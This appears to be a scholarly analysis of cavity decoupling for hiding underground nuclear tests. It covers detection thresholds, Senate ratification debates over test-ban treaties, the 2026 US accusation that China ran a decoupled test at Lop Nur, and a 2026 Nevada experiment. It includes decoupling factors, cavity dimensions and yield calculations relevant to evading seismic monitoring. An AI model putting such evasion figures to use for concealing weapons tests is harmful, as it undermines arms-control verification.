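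The best argument for caution may come from the National Research Council's own figures. For regions where seismic waves travel well, it estimates that the main seismic stations of the International Monitoring System in 2007 had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a coupled explosion of 90 tons, and a 10 per cent chance at 35 tons. Multiplying these yields by the decoupling factors gives a rough idea of what the same stations would miss:

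| | Yield with a 10 per cent chance of detection | Yield with a 90 per cent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled explosion | 35 tons | 90 tons |
| Hard-rock cavity, factor of 10 to 20 | 350–700 tons | 0.9–1.8 kilotons |
| Hard-rock cavity, factor of 40 | 1.4 kilotons | 3.6 kilotons |
| Salt cavity, factor of 70 | 2.5 kilotons | 6.3 kilotons |

For hard rock, the table supports the council. A tester who cautiously assumed a factor of 10 to 20 would have to stay between 350 and 700 tons, which is where the council puts its limit. For salt, the table fits less well with the statement that monitors would probably detect tests of 1 to 10 kilotons, because a 2.5-kiloton test would have a 90% chance of escaping detection by these particular stations.

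The council has good answers. The figures are averages over Europe, Asia and North Africa, and coverage is much better around known test sites. The United States also has its own stations and intelligence sources, and a tester could not be sure of achieving a decoupling factor of 70 at yields above Sterling's 0.38 kilotons. A test of one or two kilotons in salt would therefore be risky but not impossible, especially for an experienced nuclear power that needed to do it only once. At that size, the 2012 verdict depends more on the practical obstacles than on seismology, and the 2002 committee's limit of 1 or 2 kilotons is easier to defend.

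## Decoupling in the fights over treaty ratification, 1974 to 2012

After 1963, American politicians argued about cavity decoupling mainly when a treaty limiting underground tests needed the Senate's approval. Approval requires two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can block a treaty even if all 100 senators vote.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The Ford administration followed it in 1976 with a treaty that set the same limit for peaceful nuclear explosions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* recounts. Senators examined both treaties in 1977 hearings, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties*, but the Senate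 did not approve either until 1990.

In Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arms control analyst Michael Krepon describes the threshold treaty as stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. These arguments had little to do with cavities, which make an explosion look smaller than it is, because the complaint was that Soviet explosions looked too big.

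Much of the trouble in judging Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit came from the difference between Soviet and American rock. An explosion at the limit registers about magnitude 6.1 under the relation that seismologists fitted to tests in Kazakhstan. The Nevada relation would put an explosion of that magnitude at about 470 kilotons. American officials made some allowance for the difference, and the dispute was largely about whether they had allowed enough. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Four years later the Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet tests consistent with it.

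Decoupling was never a practical way around this treaty, because hiding a test above the limit would have required a spherical cavity more than 260 metres across. The two governments settled the question of verification by measuring yields directly. In 1988 each sent scientists to measure an explosion at the other's test site, and new protocols later made such measurements part of the treaty. The Senate then approved it by 98 votes to none.

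### The talks of 1977 to 1980

President Carter wanted a complete ban, and in 1977 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks. The Soviet side soon made concessions that American negotiators had sought since 1958. It accepted on-site inspections, though only with the consent of the inspected country, and agreed in principle to ten tamper-proof seismic stations on its territory. Such stations would have made cavities less useful, because a muffled explosion is easiest to detect from nearby.

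The most damaging objection inside the American government concerned the reliability of American warheads. In 1978 the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, told Carter that they could not vouch for the warheads indefinitely without testing. Military leaders also doubted that anyone could monitor small explosions. Carter responded by seeking a ban of only a few years. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 then ended any real chance of Senate approval, and the talks ended the following year without a treaty.

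The Reagan administration declined to resume negotiations on a comprehensive test ban. It said it needed tests to develop new weapons and would have to be sure the Soviet Union could not cheat. Better seismometers would not remove the stated need for tests, and they could never provide complete certainty about Soviet compliance.

### The debate of October 1999

President Clinton signed the CTBT in 1996 and sent it to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, did not bring it forward. On 30 September 1999 Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, abruptly scheduled a vote.

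Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*, reports that the staffs of two Republican senators, Jon Kyl and Paul Coverdell, had spent months secretly compiling briefing books against the treaty. One of Helms's aides had worked on nothing else for two years, while the Clinton administration had put no senior official in charge of winning support. Sykes favoured the treaty, but Richard Lugar, a Republican who opposed it, also complained on the Senate floor that presidential leadership had been "almost entirely absent".

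The Senate set aside 14 hours for debate. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, contrasted this with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which had received 8 days of hearings and 18 days on the floor. The only witness who testified specifically about verification was the deputy director of the CIA, and he did so in secret. Senators could no longer ask the Office of Technology Assessment for advice, because Congress had closed it in 1995.

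Verification became a prominent issue when *The Washington Post* reported on 3 October that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. The agency had been unable to determine whether two September events at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, were nuclear explosions.

In a Senate speech on 8 October 1999, Kyl said that decoupling could weaken a test's signal by as much as a factor of 70, so that a hidden test of 1,000 tons would look like an open one of 14 tons (Congressional Record, 1999). He called the technique "technologically simple to achieve" and suggested that Russia and China might already have used it. Later in the speech he described evasive techniques as "expensive and complex", though cheap compared with a nuclear weapons programme.

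Lugar said the suspected Russian tests took place "in a large granite cave" that muffled them, citing *The Washington Post*. Sykes replies that there is no granite on the test site itself. Natural caves are usually too shallow to contain even a very small nuclear explosion, and the large deep ones are usually full of water, which prevents muffling. On 23 September, one of the two suspicious dates, Norwegian monitors could have detected an event as small as magnitude 1.84 at the site, but they found none. Sykes calculates that any explosion that day must have been below about one ton if coupled, and was probably no more than 15 tons even if fully decoupled in hard rock.

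American intelligence had also raised a false alarm about the same site two years earlier. In August 1997 the CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test. The alert was based on a seismic event under the Kara Sea, which seismologists in four Western countries identified within weeks as a small earthquake. In November the CIA accepted that the event was not nuclear, but would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

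The two sides also applied different standards. Kyl and Helms objected that nobody could verify a ban on explosions of every size. The American government's goal was to identify evasive tests of "about a few kilotons" across broad areas of the globe. Daschle accepted that some small tests would escape detection and answered that "no arms control treaty is 100 percent verifiable". He wanted a system that would detect any test large enough to undermine the American deterrent. Richards and Zavales observe about the earlier negotiations that scientists can estimate what a network will detect, but that whether this is good enough is a political question.

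### The 70-kiloton claim

Lott made the most alarming statement about cavities. He cited Larry Turnbull, the chief scientist of the intelligence community's arms control staff, who considered decoupling "credible for many countries" and said it could reduce a test's seismic signal by up to a factor of 70. Lott himself concluded that "a 70-kiloton test can be made to look like a 1-kiloton test" and said that the monitoring system could not detect it. Helms made a similar claim about a 60-kiloton test.

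In 2012 the National Research Council quoted Lott's sentence without naming him and called it "doubly false". A 70-kiloton explosion cannot be fully decoupled, and the International Monitoring System would detect the signal of a one-kiloton explosion with confidence.

Lott's first mistake was to treat 70 as a property of decoupling in general. The figure comes from Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton explosion in a cavity about 33 metres across. It tells a tester what to expect from a larger explosion only if the cavity's volume grows in proportion to the yield. Lott multiplied the yield by 184 and left out the cavity. The table uses the Office of Technology Assessment's rule of a 25-metre radius for one kiloton in salt to put it back:

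| | Yield | Multiple of Sterling's yield | Diameter of the cavity | Volume of the cavity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, 1966 (actual) | 0.38 kilotons | 1 | 33 metres | 20,000 cubic metres |
| Kyl's example | 1 kiloton | 2.6 | 50 metres | 65,000 cubic metres |
| Helms's example | 60 kilotons | 158 | 196 metres | 3.9 million cubic metres |
| Lott's example | 70 kilotons | 184 | 206 metres | 4.6 million cubic metres |

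Lott's cavity would have had nearly twice the volume of the Great Pyramid of Giza. Dissolving it out of salt would take about 32 million cubic metres of water, and the cavity would then have to stay open hundreds of metres underground. Building in hard rock would be no easier. J. E. Carothers, who once headed the panel that checked whether American tests would stay contained, said in 1992 that a hard-rock cavity for even 20 kilotons would be an unprecedented feat of engineering, and that he would not go into one even wearing a hard hat.

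A tester could put a 70-kiloton device in a smaller cavity, but would lose much of the muffling. The Azgir explosion of 1976, at 8 to 10 kilotons, was already too big for its cavity to muffle fully, and had a decoupling factor of only 12 to 15. A 70-kiloton explosion in the same cavity would release at least seven times as much energy.

The second mistake would remain even if someone managed to build the cavity. Scaling from the 64-kiloton coupled explosion at Azgir gives a magnitude of about 6.1 for a 70-kiloton explosion there, and a decoupling factor of 70 would lower that to about 4.25. The real Azgir explosion of 1976 registered 4.06, and European stations detected it. Lott was therefore describing a stronger signal than one detected 23 years earlier with poorer equipment.

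Kyl contradicted Lott on this point the same day. He told the Senate that the monitoring system would detect tests of one kiloton or more "if they are nonevasive". By his account, the system would therefore detect a muffled 70-kiloton test that looked like an open one-kiloton test. Analysts would still have to identify it as nuclear, but a magnitude-4 event in a salt region with few earthquakes would attract attention at once.

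Kyl's own example was far more defensible, because its yield was within a factor of three of Sterling's. He was probably too confident that a 14-ton signal would go undetected everywhere, since the National Research Council later concluded that the monitoring system could detect a coupled explosion of about that size at Novaya Zemlya. He could well have been right about regions with fewer stations.

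Turnbull's position was also more moderate than Lott's use of it suggests. The National Research Council cites Turnbull's 2002 paper for a practical limit of 10 kilotons, and Lott's example was seven times that. According to Sykes, Teller and Latter had extrapolated in the same way in 1960, when they claimed that a cavity could make a 300-kiloton explosion look like one of 1 kiloton.

The American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America had given senators better guidance on 6 October, in a joint statement that called such evasion credible only for countries with extensive testing experience and "only for yields of at most a few kilotons". Sykes reports that no senator used the debate to challenge the claims about 60 and 70 kilotons. Joe Biden, who led the argument for the treaty, promised to answer Kyl point by point the following week, and Daschle's statement on verification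 did not mention cavities.

### How much decoupling decided

The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, gives the vote as 48 in favour and 51 against, with one senator voting "present". Supporters needed 67 votes and were 19 short.

Lott's claim cannot have decided that result. Arlen Specter, a Republican who supported the treaty, said on the day Lott spoke that there were clearly not enough votes to pass it. Sykes also concludes that many senators who seemed undecided had already made up their minds. Party loyalty was also strong. According to the Congressional Record for 13 October, 55 senators voted to return to the treaty that afternoon and all 45 Democrats voted against, although a few of the 55 later supported ratification.

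The wider argument about cavities could have influenced senators earlier, through the briefing books. Christopher Ford, who was on the Senate staff in 1999 and later ran arms control policy at the State Department, recalls in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026) that cheating by decoupling was "one of our major concerns". He is defending a new accusation of decoupled testing, which may colour his memory, but the speeches partly support his account, since Kyl, Helms, Lugar and Lott all raised the subject.

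The treaty's opponents raised other matters before verification. Kyl began with a letter from six former secretaries of defense, who said ratification would have "one dominant, inescapable result", a decline in confidence that American nuclear weapons would work. He then argued that a ban would prevent safety improvements and would not stop other countries from acquiring the bomb, and he turned to verification only after that. Senator Hutchison (1999), in *Senate Floor Speech*, also opened with the deterrent value of a safe and reliable stockpile.

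Helms listed five problems with a complete ban, which the Congressional Record sets out in this order:

- Confidence in the safety and reliability of the stockpile would erode.
- The United States could not rebuild its warheads with modern technology.
- It could not add new designs.
- It could not fully protect equipment such as satellites against the effects of nuclear explosions.
- It could not be sure that other countries were complying.

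The first four would apply even if every other country complied fully with the treaty. Helms mentioned decoupling in half a sentence, as one example under the fifth.

The expert testimony most awkward for supporters was also about the stockpile, and both sides quoted the directors of the three weapons laboratories. The Energy Department planned to replace nuclear tests with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, a programme called stockpile stewardship. Senator John Warner asked the directors when the programme would be able to replace testing. Two said between 2005 and 2010, and the third, Paul Robinson of Sandia, said in 10 to 20 years. The next day all three issued a statement saying they were "confident" the programme could maintain the deterrent if Congress fully funded it, although "there can never be a guarantee".

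Some doubts about verification did not depend on cavities. Kyl pointed out that some useful experiments release less nuclear energy than four pounds of explosive. These make almost no seismic signal, so a tester needs no cavity to hide them. Decoupling was also a small part of Lugar's case. He objected that an on-site inspection would require the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, and that the penalties for cheating were weak. A text printed in the Congressional Record for 12 October called his opposition the "kiss-of-death" for the treaty.

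The treaty would very probably still have failed if everyone in the Senate had agreed that decoupling was impossible. The theory mattered more as support for the argument about the stockpile, because a ban that weakened every country's arsenal equally would have worried senators less than one that other countries could evade. Robinson connected the two in his testimony, saying that if the United States kept strictly to zero while others tested up to the limit of detection, "we will be at an intolerable disadvantage".

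### What a determined cheat could do

Robinson's argument holds without 70-kiloton tests in giant cavities, because a government that accepts a permanent ban is staking its security on how others behave. It therefore has reason to ask what a skilled and determined violator could do, and average behaviour is a poor guide to that. Nobody has caught a state using decoupling to break a test ban, but this offers little reassurance because a successful secret test would go undetected.

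Small tests can also have military value. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, as saying that most new designs could be adequately tested between one and ten kilotons. Schneider also cites a report that tests of up to 500 tons would let designers study how boosting begins. Boosting increases a weapon's yield by adding a little fusion fuel to its core, and if boosting fails, the weapon may be a dud. The National Research Council's limit for a cautious tester in hard rock is also about 500 tons. On these figures, an experienced nuclear power could learn something useful from a test it had a fair chance of hiding.

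Other weapons experts disagreed about how much it would learn. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on American nuclear weapons since 1950, told the Senate that a country would need tests of around 10 kilotons to gain real confidence in a new thermonuclear weapon, and called the value of smaller tests "minimal". Sykes adds that only about 5 per cent of American tests between 1980 and 1984 were below one kiloton, and the largest group was between 7 and 20 kilotons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States could legally test up to 150 kilotons in those years and had little reason to keep its explosions small. Hecker and Garwin may also have had different cases in mind. An established power modifying a familiar design needs less from a test than a newcomer trying to build its first hydrogen bomb.

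Supporters could accept that some cheating was possible and still favour the treaty. The National Academy of Sciences argued in 2002 that secret testing under a ban should be compared both with a ban that everyone obeys and with no ban at all. Opponents mostly made the first comparison, in which any undetected test counts against the treaty. But with no ban, a country that might hide a one-kiloton test under the treaty could openly test at 20 or 100 kilotons and learn much more.

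Specter argued in the Senate that the United States already led the world in nuclear weapons, so it had more to gain than to lose if everyone stopped testing. In the Congressional Record, he calls imperfect verification "a small risk" compared with further tests by India and Pakistan, which had both tested in 1998. Daschle added that the United States would have to watch for foreign tests with or without the treaty. Ratification would give it data from 321 monitoring sites and the possibility of on-site inspections.

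The opponents' policy weakened Robinson's argument. The United States had not tested since 1992, and Republicans who had voted against the treaty still supported the moratorium, according to *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999), a government news report that the International Information Programs published two days after the vote. American weapons designers would therefore still work without tests, while other countries could cheat or test openly and inspectors would have no right to visit a suspicious site.

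Opponents could still answer that a president can end a moratorium at any time, whereas the treaty has no expiry date. Clinton had tried to address this concern with Safeguard F, a formal condition under which the United States could withdraw if it lost confidence in an essential type of weapon. How much this reassured senators depended on whether they thought a future president would withdraw despite the political consequences, a judgment unrelated to seismology.

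### The revival after 2009

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". Biden, now vice-president, had said that in rejecting the treaty in 1999 the Senate had made, or was about to make, its "most serious mistake" ever.

Supporters now had better evidence on monitoring. The seismologist Gregory van der Vink wrote in a report for the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that supports arms control, that the seismic data available for detecting secret tests had grown about tenfold in a decade. Methods that use regional waves to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes had been experimental in 1999 and had begun to enter routine use in 2004 and 2005.

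North Korea's nuclear test in May 2009 gave both supporters and opponents of the treaty an argument. Seismic stations clearly recorded an explosion, but monitors detected no radioactive material from it. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* suggested that supporters would see the test as a reason for on-site inspections, which a state can demand only once the treaty is in force. Opponents could reply that without radioactive material nobody had proved the explosion was nuclear, and that North Korea could block inspections by refusing to ratify.

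The test is also relevant to decoupling, though nobody has suggested that it took place in a large cavity. Specialists who doubt that a state could hide a decoupled test rely partly on the expectation that radioactive gas would leak out. North Korea had tested only once before, yet monitors detected no such gas from its second test. A coupled explosion is probably easier to contain, but this is still a reason not to assume that an inexperienced country's test will leak detectably.

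Obama sought to ratify the test ban but left office in 2017 without having asked the Senate to vote on it. His administration spent much of its influence with the Senate in 2010 on New START, a treaty with Russia limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Officials then said they would inform senators about the technical progress since 1999 before seeking a vote. The National Research Council's review, which corrected the 70-kiloton claim, came out in March 2012.

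More knowledge about earthquakes and explosions did little to change the political argument. *Correcting the Most Serious Mistake* (2022), a history of American policy on the treaty, calls the debate since 1999 "remarkably static", with Republicans still arguing that the treaty can't be verified and Democrats that it would preserve an American advantage. Detection had improved greatly, but the National Research Council had found little new on decoupling. A senator who had worried about cavities in 1999 could learn that monitors would detect smaller signals, but no new nuclear experiment had shown how small a signal a cavity would produce.

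## The American accusation against China and the 2026 cavity experiment

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed forum in Geneva, that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its activities. Most of the earlier argument over cavities had concerned tests that a state might carry out in the future. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls DiNanno's statement the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT.

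### What the two governments said

In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) gave no evidence for the claim. He also said that China had been "preparing for tests with designated yields in the hundreds of tons", but he gave no yield for the 2020 test.

Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control and nonproliferation, gave some evidence on 17 February at a public event in Washington. He said that a seismic station at Makanchi, Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time, according to the Hudson Institute's transcript, *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and said it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast. Six days later in Geneva, he called it a "probable explosion", according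 to the Associated Press's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

In Washington, Yeaw also said it was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs" that the event had involved a nuclear chain reaction. Seismic graphs can't show that, because conventional explosives fired all at once move the ground in much the same way. Only radioactive material or intelligence could establish that the explosion was nuclear. When a reporter asked whether the American conclusion rested on intelligence, Yeaw would not add to what he had already said.

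China rejected the accusation. On 11 February a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called it "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. China's ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, said on 23 February that his country had never violated the treaty. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) points out that China did not comment on the seismic events themselves.

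### The announcement of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, just over three months before DiNanno's speech, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later, he said in a television interview, quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, that Russia and China were testing deep underground, where people felt only "a little bit of a vibration". Energy Secretary Chris Wright later said that the American tests would not include nuclear explosions.

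DiNanno mentioned the president's announcement just before accusing China, and explained that "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese testing. Yeaw said Trump had not yet decided what to do.

The order of events fits both China's account, in which the accusation is an excuse, and the American account, in which Trump was reacting to information that officials had not yet made public. American suspicion of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, predates the 2025 announcement. In August 2019 the State Department reported that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, though it did not conclude that China had broken the treaty. Another report, published in June 2020, mentioned extensive excavation at Lop Nur and possible preparations to operate the site all year round. Neither report is evidence of the alleged test on 22 June 2020.

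Yeaw also revived an argument from the 1999 Senate debate. He quoted Paul Robinson's warning of an "intolerable disadvantage" and said that a test ban becomes a "fig leaf" if states can learn a lot from tests too small to detect.

### What the monitoring stations recorded

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the International Monitoring System. On the day of DiNanno's speech, its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020 (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). More detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

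After Yeaw gave the exact time, Floyd said in a second CTBTO statement that the network had detected two very small seismic events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. They were far below about 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the network can identify an explosion as a possible nuclear test, so the data alone could not establish their cause.

The two statements are hard to reconcile. The first seemed to rule out a nuclear explosion, but one remains possible if nobody can tell what caused the events. Part of the confusion probably comes from a loose use of "detecting". On 6 February Floyd gave 500 tonnes as the limit for detecting nuclear tests, and on 17 February as the limit for identifying them. The second version must be right, because the network had detected two much smaller events. By the relation for tests in Kazakhstan, a coupled explosion of 500 tonnes has a magnitude of about 4.2, and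 its waves would be about 30 times as strong as those of a magnitude 2.75 event.

Yeaw complained that the CTBTO had claimed in the autumn of 2025 to be able to detect any test anywhere, and had admitted to limits only after DiNanno's speech. He had some grounds for this, since even the February press releases carry a standard note describing the network's purpose as ensuring "that no nuclear test explosion goes undetected". Floyd (2026) was franker in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, delivered in Geneva on 23 February. He said the network could not determine the origin of everything it registered, and that its designers had never meant it to work alone. He added that better technology was available, at a cost.

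Floyd did not mention cavities, so his limit presumably applies to coupled explosions. If decoupling reduces the signal by a factor of 20, and amplitude is proportional to yield, a 10-kiloton test in a cavity would produce the same signal as a coupled 500-ton test. The 500-ton figure is for identification worldwide, and seismologists can do better at known test sites. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of the Livermore laboratory, who wrote that recordings of past tests at a site could help the network detect new explosions there of a few tons or less.

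The location of the events is another problem, because Yeaw placed the explosion "right near" the test site, while the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) puts both events more than 100 kilometres away from it. Floyd's published coordinates for the two events are also about 60 kilometres apart. An underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce two shocks in quick succession, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). But a collapse would not happen 60 kilometres from the explosion, and a fully decoupled explosion should leave its cavity standing. Seismologists can't locate such weak events accurately, so the true positions may be quite different. Yeaw described only one explosion, so one of the two events is unexplained wherever they were.

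NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological foundation, gave the accusation its best independent support. In a press release of 19 February, which Liang quotes, it reported a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18, with P-waves that were strong compared with the S-waves, as in an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, because an earthquake sends out stronger S-waves in some directions than in others and a single station may lie in a weak direction. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence".

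On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to the same test site. Its waves were about 110 times as strong as those of the 2020 event, which made it much easier to compare with earlier events. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, made this comparison using recordings from several distances in central Asia, and found that the 2022 event resembled past earthquakes more than past nuclear tests.

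### How large an explosion would fit the signal

Yeaw said that the yield was "impossible to tell" from a reading of magnitude 2.75, and a rough calculation shows why. The relation for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan gives

2.75 = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

log₁₀ Y ≈ −2.27

Y ≈ 0.0054 kilotons

or about 5 tons, if the explosion was coupled. For an explosion in a cavity, Yeaw mentioned decoupling factors of 20, 40 or more. The simplest method is to multiply the 5 tons by the decoupling factor, which treats amplitude as proportional to yield. Applying the formula's own slope throughout gives much larger yields:

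| Decoupling factor | Yield if amplitude is proportional to yield | Yield with a slope of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (coupled) | 5 tons | 5 tons |
| 10 | 54 tons | 120 tons |
| 20 | 110 tons | 290 tons |
| 40 | 215 tons | 740 tons |
| 70 | 380 tons | 1,560 tons |

The last row is the least relevant, because the factor of 70 comes from salt, and China's tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock.

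Even the figure of 5 tons is very uncertain. The Kazakhstan formula describes another test site, and most of the explosions used to derive it were hundreds or thousands of times as powerful. The Nevada relation for wet tuff would give 36 tons, and scaling down from the 64-kiloton explosion at Azgir gives about 31 tons. Dando estimated perhaps tens of tons for a coupled explosion, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton for one in a large cavity. The magnitude may also be off. An error of 0.3 would not be surprising for one weak signal, and under the Kazakhstan formula it would change the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5.

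Even with better formulas, a single magnitude cannot determine both the yield and the decoupling factor. Depending on the factor assumed, the signal could fit almost any yield from a few tons to more than a kiloton.

The signal's frequencies probably can't settle the matter either. Scaled down from the National Research Council's figures for 10 kilotons, the corner frequency, above which the spectrum falls off, would be about 25 cycles per second for a coupled explosion of 5 tons and about 45 for a decoupled one of 215 tons. Makanchi is about 700 kilometres from Lop Nur, and waves that travel that far carry little usable energy above 20 cycles per second. Below that frequency, the two spectra would look much the same.

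The signal also fits events other than nuclear tests. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst (not the energy secretary), told Science that a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" could have produced it. In his view, nothing the United States had revealed about the signal was unique to explosions, to nuclear devices or to the Chinese test site. A small earthquake is also possible. Because small events of every kind produce weak signals, a weak signal is not evidence of a cavity. If American officials know that China used decoupling, they must have learned it from evidence other than the signal's magnitude.

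The alleged test is still physically plausible. Much of the range in the table is below the National Research Council's limit of about 500 tons for a cautious tester in hard rock. A fully decoupled explosion of 215 tons would need a spherical cavity only about 30 metres across. China also has more to learn from small tests than the United States, because it carried out only 45 tests before 1997, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. But these points would apply to any other unexplained event of magnitude 2.75 near Lop Nur.

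Yeaw counted any experiment with a self-sustaining chain reaction as "yield-producing", even the very small ones known as hydronuclear experiments. Liang considers the possibility that China carried out a hydronuclear experiment, but this looks unlikely because such an experiment would not have produced a signal of magnitude 2.75.

### Satellite images and reprocessed recordings

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Rodgers and Bermudez looked for visible signs of a test. They compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. The result is inconclusive, as they say, because China could have tested in another part of the site or dug the cavity before March, and a contained explosion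 in a cavity might leave no mark on the surface.

They also searched earthquake catalogues and found no event at Lop Nur that day, which adds little because public catalogues leave out many events as small as magnitude 2.75. They misleadingly claim that the area's geology suits decoupling because Lop Nur is "built into a salt lake". A dry lake bed is very different from a thick body of salt deep underground, and the National Research Council found no salt thick enough for decoupling at the Chinese test site.

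The nearest event they found was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, at 6:38 p.m. local time. It is almost certainly the event that *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* lists at 10:38 Greenwich Mean Time, with a magnitude of 3.87. The event occurred 80 minutes after the alleged test, and neither study treats it as a candidate for the test.

In that second study, Kitov reprocessed the International Monitoring System's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020. Standard software detects an event when the ground motion suddenly becomes stronger. Kitov's program instead searched for signals with the same shape as those of known earlier events, which he used as templates. This method can find signals too weak to stand out from the noise, and Kitov estimates that it lowers the detection threshold by about a factor of ten.

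The program found 30 events in the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Two-thirds occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested to Kitov that most were blasts at open-pit mines or other industrial activity. No analyst had checked the events. Kitov did not identify any of them as an event at the test site, and he did not discuss the signal at 09:18. The news reports he was working from gave only a date, and he processed three days because he did not know which time zone the date was in.

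The method could easily have missed a test. At stations within the region, a template works only for events within several kilometres of the original one, and Kitov had 76 templates for an area of roughly 580,000 square kilometres. He took them from a catalogue that starts in 2003, seven years after China's last announced test, so none of them came from a known nuclear explosion. His study is more useful for showing the region's background activity. The CTBTO's reviewed catalogue is complete there only above about magnitude 4 and omits many smaller events. If most of Kitov's 30 events are real, a couple of small events on a given day would not be unusual.

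### Evidence that could settle the question

China probably has the best seismic evidence. Its earthquake administration runs a large network of seismometers, which is mostly closed to outsiders. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, told Science that his Chinese colleagues "surely have such data sets" and that other countries should encourage China to share them. With data from several nearby stations, seismologists could locate the events much better and see whether the weak S-waves appear in every direction. Yeaw said that China had refused to allow monitoring stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its Nevada site.

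Inspectors could look for the cavity itself by measuring small changes in gravity or in the ground's electrical resistance, or by recording seismic waves that they generate themselves. Any radioactive xenon from June 2020 would have decayed long ago, but a cavity in hard rock could well still be there. Inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. In 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty, and said that it was not pursuing ratification. So when Yeaw complains that the treaty can't deal with very small tests, he is partly complaining about a system that his own government has helped to keep incomplete.

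The two governments could still agree on less formal measures. Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese test sites, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association has called for technical talks. Yeaw said that the United States had raised its concerns with China and Russia.

The United States may also have unpublished evidence. Science lists several possibilities: pictures of equipment being moved into a tunnel, intercepted conversations between weapons scientists, or radioactive particles collected by American aircraft. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a briefing from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, noted on 17 February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation. PISM still inferred that the United States was highly confident in its conclusions, because members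 of Congress with access to the intelligence had not disputed them. That is a weak reason, since secrecy rules limit what those members can say in public.

Yeaw told the Geneva conference that he believed "more will be coming". CTBTO's *Press Releases* shows no further statement on the event between 17 February and early July. By the end of September, NNSA wrote that the United States had "determined" that China carried out a decoupled test at Lop Nur. This was firmer than Yeaw's "probable explosion", but NNSA cited only DiNanno's speech as support. Singh, reporting for Reuters the same day, still described the test as an allegation.

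### The experiment in P Tunnel

NNSA made that statement when it announced its chemical explosion of 30 September 2026 in P Tunnel, in Area 12 of the Nevada test site. The announcement leaves out the size of the charge, the dimensions of the chamber and the measurements. An outsider would need all three to compare the result with Project Cowboy or the Soviet charges in Kirghizia.

The researchers used accelerometers, which can record violent motion close to an explosion, and seismometers, which register much weaker motion farther away. They also used infrasound sensors, which detect sound too low for people to hear. An underground explosion can produce such sound by shaking the surface. Other sensors recorded electromagnetic signals and the weather.

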